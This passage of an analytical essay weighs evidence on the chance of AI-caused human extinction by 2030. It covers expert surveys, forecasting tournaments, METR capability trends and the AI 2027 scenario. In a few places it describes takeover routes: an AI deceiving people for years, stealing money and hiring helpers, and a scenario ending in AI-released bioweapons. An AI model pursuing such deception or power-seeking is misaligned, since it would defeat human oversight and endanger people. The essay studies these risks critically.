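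The study supports one part of Ng's reasoning and weakens another. He worried that a rogue system might gain access to nuclear weapons, and RAND's team thinks those weapons would probably not be enough to cause extinction. But the team found two other routes to extinction that he did not discuss in his calculation, and it could not rule out either. The results matter little for most of Carlsmith's chain, because a system could take power from people without killing them all. Carlsmith thought a system might do this largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

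*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls the claim that extinction would be very hard to cause "vastly overconfident". It objects that the study leaves out much of what worries leading researchers, and suggests that an AI system could steal money and hire people to do whatever it needed. The objection about omissions is fair, and Soares would make it against any list of methods. But the reply concedes that such scenarios are speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove them, so it supports a high estimate no better than RAND's study supports a low one.

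Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all. Like Coxon's "could", this is compatible with almost any probability. His team gave no probability that a system would gain the four abilities, and they were sceptical of forecasts that put a number on extinction. A forecast based on RAND's four requirements would need an estimate for each of them. It could not treat them as independent, because a system that could deceive people for years while persuading them to help it could probably gain control of factories and laboratories much more easily.

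## Surveys of experts and forecasting tournaments

Because nobody can calculate the probability of extinction from AI using data, several groups have asked informed people for their best guesses and compared the answers. These studies measure what people believe and how much they disagree, but whether the beliefs are also evidence about AI depends on what the people know. A thousand AI researchers who give extinction a 5% chance have nothing comparable to the satellite images and long record of checkable forecasts that meteorologists use to predict rain.

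Almost none of these studies included a question about 2030. Their questions usually have a deadline of 2100 or a century away, if they have one, and often cover outcomes broader than extinction.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those with working addresses.

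Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Version of the question, 2023 | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

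The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Respondents also disagreed a lot. On the question with no deadline, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

The version about losing control should have received figures no higher than the version in the first row, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. Instead it received the highest figures, as it had in 2022. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but random groups of this size should not differ in this direction. Perhaps naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to picture. That would be the mistake Andrew Ng had in mind when he cited Kahneman's tsunami example, and AI researchers seem to have made it here. But the change in wording only doubled the median, and Ng's own figure is hundreds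 of thousands of times lower.

Adding a deadline of 100 years made little difference to the researchers' answers. Either they expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline. In the second case, their answers would be a poor guide to the risk by any particular date.

We can still get a rough figure for 2030 from other answers in the survey. Respondents' combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between these points gives about 16% by 2030. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run outcome of such machines for humanity would be "extremely bad", such as extinction. Multiplying 16% by 5% gives 0.8%. This probably overstates the typical respondent's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030, because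 it includes disasters with survivors and disasters that happen decades after the machines arrive. It could be too low if the people who expect the machines soonest are also the most afraid of them.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation was in the news. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. The median answer to the general question rose from 5% in the previous survey to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%.

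The doubling of the median may reflect only a small change of opinion. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the wording. In the new survey, 51% did so across the three versions combined. When many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, the median can jump from one to the other if a few people in every hundred change their answers. The small rise in the mean also suggests a modest shift.

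AI Impacts published these answers more than 18 months after respondents gave them. The answers cannot reflect anything researchers learned in 2025 or 2026, including from the incidents of summer 2026.

None of these figures is strictly a probability of extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she broadened the question to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments. A headline reporting a "5% risk of extinction" therefore overstates what researchers said, perhaps by a lot.

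### The people who did not answer

Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. If those who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

AI Impacts tried to keep people's views on extinction risk from affecting who took its 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for taking part. Human extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 95% of the people who answered any questions reached the end, which means few can have quit because extinction was mentioned.

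Grace's best evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. For them, the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Fear of AI is unlikely to have drawn these people to the survey, yet their median estimate was also 5%.

That makes it unlikely that the result came from people already very worried about AI being more likely to respond. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that researchers who find such questions silly ignored the invitation. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined the invitation a link where they could explain why. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it, too few to tell us much. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences that they expected such research to have.

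A small nonresponse bias could move the median below 5%. In the 2023 survey, about 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from human-level machines, so about 42% gave less. If 52% of the researchers who didn't reply would have given less than 5%, the median for everyone contacted would have been below 5%. A difference of that size is quite possible, but the median would probably have fallen only to something like 3%. For it to fall to one in a million, most nonrespondents would have to hold a view that is rare among respondents.

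Women replied about two-thirds as often as average and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so a proportionate number of replies from them would have raised the figures. These biases are small and partly cancel out.

### Choosing whom to ask

The choice of respondents can affect survey results far more than non-response does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers put almost the same question to an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges to choose from, but the answers were probably high mainly because people who attend an event about existential risk from AI are already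 worried about it.

A similar problem affects the interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that the non-profit Palisade Research released after Coxon's resignation. Several interviewees talked openly about extinction. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), Palisade acknowledges that the group is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams were overrepresented. The interviews are evidence that some insiders hold these views, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

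The AI Impacts surveys also don't settle Coxon's claim about what "the people building AI" believe. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the 2024 survey think it probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names.

Experts in AI also may not know the arguments about extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about them were the least concerned. One explanation is that the arguments are good and convince people who study them. Another is that people who are already worried study the arguments, while others find them implausible at first sight and never read further. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations.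 That would require teaching the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers and seeing whether their answers changed.

In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, since a researcher may give a catastrophe a one in ten chance and still name misinformation first because it is already happening.

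A poll by the technology publication Cybernews comes closer to the near-term question. In October 2026 it asked 103 people who had written AI papers whether an AI system that can improve itself might pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. The five-year period ends in autumn 2031, close to the deadline in Coxon's post. These answers don't give a probability of extinction. A respondent could have chosen "very plausible" because she feared a wave of cyberattacks, or because she thought there was a 2% chance that everyone would die.

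### Wording and anchors

Grace and colleagues found that seemingly unimportant changes in wording could move the answers by decades. In the combined forecast, the chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people reached 50% in 2047, but the chance that they could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close together. The 50% date for tasks also depended on the form of the answer. It was about 17 years away when people named the date directly, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

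The way a question is asked has had its most extreme effect on estimates of extinction risk. In a related study, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their answers were lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million, which is about as large as the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Ng's 1 in 10 million.

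AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results. Grace argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across some small probabilities, give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared in only one study.

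These are fair points about AI researchers, who are used to numbers. But the result still suggests that many people have no definite probability of extinction in mind until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever cues the question gives them. A comparison with lightning lowers the answer, and a scale from 0 to 100 raises it. Grace is right that the lower answers aren't necessarily better, but we have no reason to prefer the higher ones either.

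Published estimates can also anchor later ones. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave answers of about 10% to the AI Impacts question. The models had probably learned from text that includes the published results of expert surveys, so these are hardly 241 new opinions. Similarly, a researcher who has seen "5%" or "10%" in the news and repeats it in the next survey makes the figure look better supported without adding any evidence. titotal imagines one thinker's guess spreading through a community in this way.

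### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs studies of forecasting, tried something more demanding than a survey. Over several months, it had AI experts and superforecasters estimate various risks, explain their reasoning and try to change one another's minds. There were payments for persuading others. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call it the best exercise of its kind that they know of, although they reject its numbers. These were the estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

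| Group | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Forecasters in the tournament also gave separate estimates for catastrophes short of extinction. Their extinction estimates are therefore closer to measuring extinction alone than those from AI Impacts, which may partly explain why they are lower.

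The typical AI expert gave a probability about eight times as high as the typical superforecaster did, but the two groups' answers overlap. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median.

Both medians cover the period to 2100, so they provide little information about the risk by 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, the AI experts' 3% would come to about 0.3% by the end of 2030, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.04%. But an even spread is only a convenient assumption, as it was with Hubinger's ten-year figure.

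The tournament's organisers wrote that "few minds were changed" by the arguments, even among the most active participants. The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a second study, the Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk, to find out why the two sides still disagreed. Molly Hickman, who worked at the institute and later joined the forecasting website Metaculus, writes in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that much of the disagreement came from basic differences in worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor add that these differences go beyond AI.

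This kind of disagreement might begin with the choice of comparison. One person may compare AI to earlier inventions that frightened people and then became ordinary, like search engines. Another may compare it to the arrival of a more intelligent species, which has often gone badly for the less intelligent ones. Both could read the same paper about a misbehaving AI system, find roughly what they expected, and barely change their estimates. By Bayes' theorem, to resolve the disagreement they would need an observation to which they had assigned very different probabilities in advance. If they can't find one, months of discussion won't change their estimates.

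The participants spent months on the question in 2022 and had a financial reason to persuade one another, but their estimates still differed by a factor of eight or more. This shows that none of them had evidence strong enough to convince an informed opponent, though it doesn't show which group is right.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine the two of them predicting an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Anyone would want to see their evidence before taking the figure seriously. They think people forget to ask for evidence when the subject is AI, because probabilities usually come from a reliable method and so can sound more scientific than they are.

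Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is *inductive*, from the frequency of similar events. An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash from the records of similar drivers. The estimate varies somewhat with the records used, but the error might be only 20% or so. Comparisons are looser for political events. Before the Greek debt crisis of 2015, no country had left the euro, but forecasters could look at other failed negotiations and other withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps estimate how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or to lose control of it.

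Forecasters can also estimate a probability deductively, from a theory of how the event would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works for only one extinction risk, asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the pattern to larger, rarer ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. No tested theory of this kind exists for AI, where the risk depends on future inventions and on what companies and governments do. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it to the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these comparisons much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and even a perfect comparison would not show whether people could control the system.

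That leaves *subjective* probability, in which the forecaster relies on judgement and gives a number without showing how she got it. Narayanan and Kapoor call these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that tournament participants gave and found speculation that anyone might produce. One suggestion was that an AI system might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Superforecasters have methods that improve their predictions about politics, but no method helps much when there is little evidence.

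Skeptics suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and among those who work on AI safety, giving a high estimate can be a way to show commitment. Many forecasters belong to communities that were already worried about extinction. Skeptics see no reason why averaging forecasts should help if most of the forecasters share the same biases.

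One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is less convincing. Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure that the chance of a disaster is one in a million and 40% sure that it is 2.5%. The usual scoring rules reward her for reporting the average, about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that her "true belief" might be closer to the median, which is one in a million. But the average is the right figure to report here, for the same reason as with Bates's simulations.

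Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest when a forecaster supports "10%" with only her expertise and intuition. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who gave his reasons at each step. He also guessed his inputs, but a reader can see which guesses matter and change them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that explanations help, and they ask forecasters to publish their process and evidence. They praise the tournament for doing so.

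They also judge forecasts about AI by Friedman and Zeckhauser's three parts of confidence, and conclude that the forecasts do badly on two of them, because the evidence is poor and reasonable people disagree widely.

### Two forecasters and a floor of 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to question whether a good record is enough reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain her numbers. Two forecasters, F and G, predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, such as an event with a one in a million chance.

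F is obviously better, and on the rarest events G is wrong by a factor of thousands. Forecasters commonly use two scores. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an event with a 0.1% chance doesn't happen. F's Brier penalty is 0.001², or one in a million, and G's is 0.01², or one in ten thousand. G's penalty is a hundred times larger, but both are too small to notice next to the effect of ordinary luck in predicting elections.

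Narayanan and Kapoor work out the size of the problem in four steps.

1. F and G give different answers only when the true probability is below 1%, which happens for one event in a hundred.
2. On those events, F's expected advantage is roughly 0.01 under the logarithmic score and 0.0001 under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, that shrinks to 0.0001 and 0.000001.
3. Luck makes each forecaster's score vary, with a variance of about 0.1 per forecast. After N forecasts, her average score is typically off by about √(0.1/N).
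4. For F to be 95% likely to come out ahead, this error has to be much smaller than her advantage. That takes on the order of 1/0.01⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a hundred million, and 1/0.01⁶ under the Brier score, or a trillion.

Nobody will ever make enough forecasts to reveal a systematic tendency to overestimate rare risks, which Narayanan and Kapoor conclude is "simply empirically undetectable". But under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. A forecaster who cares about her record therefore has much less to lose by staying at 1% than by going to zero.

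However, the numbers are so large partly because of the assumption that F and G predict *different* events, which lets differences in luck outweigh the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, because they would give identical answers 99% of the time. A rough calculation with the same floor of 1% suggests that about 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either score, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%.

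Overestimates are also easier to detect by counting outcomes than by comparing scores. Suppose G has said "1%" about 300 independent events and none of them has happened. If 1% were right each time, she would have had only about a 5% chance of seeing none. We could in principle use the same method on the two groups in the tournament. Suppose AI experts gave 3% and superforecasters 0.38% to each of 100 independent events. If none of them happened, that result would be about 14 times as probable on the superforecasters' figures as on the experts'.

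Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that nobody could detect such a bias, but they could reasonably reply that there aren't 100 events comparable to human extinction by AI. We could test whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare floods, coups and bank failures. We would then have to assume that she judges superintelligence the same way, which brings back the problem of the reference class.

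### Hickman's defence of probabilities

Hickman replies that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Phrases such as "no chance" or "very unlikely" mean different things to different people, so a phrase used in place of a number is still a guess and is harder to examine.

In her example, one person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. They agree that they would worry more if AI helped to shut down the American power grid for a day in a cyberattack. The first thinks such an attack has a 1% chance and the second thinks 80%. After an attack, she suggests, the first might move to one in a thousand, while the second might move only to 10.2% because he already expected it.

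That last figure is impossible under the rules of probability. Learning that something with a 1% chance has happened can make another event at most 100 times as likely, so the first person can't go higher than one in 10,000. The slip rather supports Hickman's case, because if she had written that one person would become "much more worried" and the other "slightly more worried", nobody could have checked whether this made sense.

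She also argues that forecasts can be useful without a clear reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. The forecasters had combined confusing signals into an estimate that moved in the right direction.

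This shows what forecasting can do, but it doesn't rebut Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasters have a track record in politics. The forecasters could draw on many past invasions and on satellite images of troops gathering, and they learned the outcome within three months. A forecast of extinction by AI has none of these advantages. People would also have learned something about the forecasters if the estimate had moved from 34% to 70% and no invasion had followed, but nobody would be alive to learn from a correct forecast of extinction.

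Hickman also suggests keeping track of who is right about AI in the short term. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, she argues, people should trust him less when he says AI is all hype. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They think a good record of predicting AI milestones is evidence that a forecaster will predict other milestones well, but not that he will predict extinction well.

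The two positions are easier to reconcile if we split the forecast into parts. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2029 and a 1% chance that, if it arrives, it kills everyone by the end of 2030. His estimate of extinction from this cause is 0.1%. If he has badly underestimated how fast AI improves, he may have to raise the 10% to 40%, which raises his total to 0.4%. But that mistake doesn't show that his 1% was wrong. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who answered his questions likewise differed mainly over whether people would contain the damage, and questions about test scores and release dates don't measure skill at judging that.

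### Whether uncertainty favours low estimates

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty undermines low estimates as well as high ones. If nobody has the past cases, theory or track record to support an estimate of 10%, nobody can support one in a million either.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that even the superforecasters' figures may be "vast overestimates". When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that a p(doom) of 15% made her an optimist about technology, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic, which would put an optimist's figure at around 0.015%. They give no reference class or theory to support that number, and their own argument implies that none exists.

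They explain in a note that they concentrate on overestimates because they find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive. They also consider those reasons outside the scope of the essay, because people use high estimates to justify restrictions on AI. They argue that whoever wants the restrictions bears the burden of evidence. That argument, like Ng's remark about proving a negative, is about who has to justify a policy, and someone could accept it while thinking that the risk is 10%.

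Grace claims less for her surveys than their critics or the headlines suggest. She writes that AI Impacts does not treat the answers as reliable forecasts and that people should respond to them with more careful analysis, not act on the exact numbers. The answers do show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People have often assumed that nobody in the field does, and if that were true, the public would have good reason to feel reassured.

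By the same standard, the experts' survey answers must also be some evidence about the risk. If unanimous answers of 0% would have been a reason to lower one's estimate, a median of 5% or 10% should leave it higher than those zeros would have. The strength of this evidence depends on how often experts give similar answers about technologies that turn out to be harmless. If physicists, chemists and geneticists had usually given a similar figure when asked whether their field would end humanity, the likelihood ratio would be close to 1, and the AI researchers' answers would change the estimate very little.

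## Capability trends and forecasts with dates

People who predict the year dangerous AI will arrive usually extrapolate from a trend in AI capabilities. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Expert surveys are little help in predicting the year because hardly any included questions about 2030.

### What a time horizon measures

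METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI model then attempts each task six times. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects it to complete half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

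To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1 and the horizon were 16 hours, the model would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third.

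*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Models then began to get too capable for the test to measure well. The version that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person eight hours or longer, so there were few harder tasks to show where a model that solved most of those would start to fail. In May, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

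In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can do now doubles every 3.6 months.

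The models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but they can't easily check a choice between two research directions this way.

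*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of treating the uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could plausibly change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But at 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about four months.

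Fithian (2026) reports in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So even when the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the amount models actually improve with each doubling can vary widely.

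The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Closing this gap would take between five and seven doublings, or about two years if progress on these tasks matches the recent pace. The gap is a reason to expect a delay, but it doesn't imply that models will never catch up.

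### How much AI speeds up AI research

Most forecasts of superintelligence within a few years assume that AI will accelerate AI research. Until recently, the public evidence on whether it does came mainly from AI companies. Between August and October 2026, METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup.

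The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace of progress (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on an index that combines benchmark scores. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so on this estimate AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

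The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also acknowledged that progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026), which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

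Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about the most important part of the argument.

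Even if the speed-up is real, it would lead to a runaway loop only if AI got better at research faster than research got harder. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation needs the same amount of work, the second will take six months, the third three, and so on, so that any number of generations would fit into 24 months. But if each generation needs twice as much work as the last, every one will take 12 months.

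METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, but said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks.

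There is some evidence that AI raises workers' productivity more than it speeds up research. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's measured progress only doubled. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and the employees may have exaggerated. But one would expect part of the gap if faster workers still have to wait for experiments, computing power and one another's decisions. Staff also told METR that research advanced mainly with AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

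OpenAI's figures for its own research show that its agents are improving rapidly but still fail at many tasks. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

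A METR-style curve fitted to these figures, a rough calculation from very few points, would put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That implies a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's, but the October horizon is still just over a twentieth of a working week. At 80% success, the same calculation gives hardly any growth. This fits Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the best-known forecasts would imply. An agent that fails half the time can still speed up researchers who check its work, but a company could not replace those researchers with it.

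### How *AI 2027* turns trends into dates

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. It describes AI systems taking over AI research in 2027 and quickly becoming superintelligent. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and his co-authors wanted the AI 2027 story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, and that vaguer statements are more likely to be true. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, but they never claimed that each event would probably happen in the month given.

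The group's forecasts use a series of milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI that a leading company would keep instead of its human software engineers if it had to choose. A *superhuman AI researcher* is one that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The next milestone is systems that outperform top experts at virtually every task, followed by superintelligence.

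The group first extrapolated METR's time-horizon trend to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the horizon will keep doubling at a constant rate or start doubling faster.

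The table shows how much these choices matter. It starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, extends it at a constant rate, and uses invented thresholds.

| Horizon that an automated coder needs | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |

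The 40-hour figure was measured, and both doubling times describe past data, but the threshold and the assumption that either rate will continue are guesses. Together, these two guesses move the forecast date by more than four years.

The group now prefers to extrapolate from estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. These estimates are closer to what it wants to predict, but much of the data is self-reported, and someone still has to decide how large a speed-up counts as full automation.

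The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was late 2029, more than two years later than in the scenario. By April he had moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR then published its findings about Anthropic. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

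They also compared the new evidence with their earlier predictions. A speed-up of 1.7 times from AI was five months ahead of the original scenario. Their newer forecasting model did much worse, since even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They examined several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

Such a bad miss is a reason to expect faster progress and to trust the model less. Rerunning the same model and keeping only the trajectories that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Those trajectories had low probability under a model that had just failed, so the result deserves little confidence. Also requiring a smaller speed-up in May made the predicted date later.

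Their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The agreement among these methods counts for less because several of them rely on the same data from Anthropic. If the true acceleration were 1.3 times, which METR said would not surprise it, AI's share would be only about 1.2 times, and the five-month lead over the scenario would probably disappear.

### Later forecasts, and forecasts that were too late

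Other forecasters give much later dates for roughly equally capable systems. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The forecasters estimated when most of a panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, using a demanding standard: AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume this happens before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

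In late July 2026, the combined forecast on the prediction website Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. These dates differ from the institute's partly because the definitions differ. None of the three forecasts is for superintelligence, and all three came before METR's study of Anthropic.

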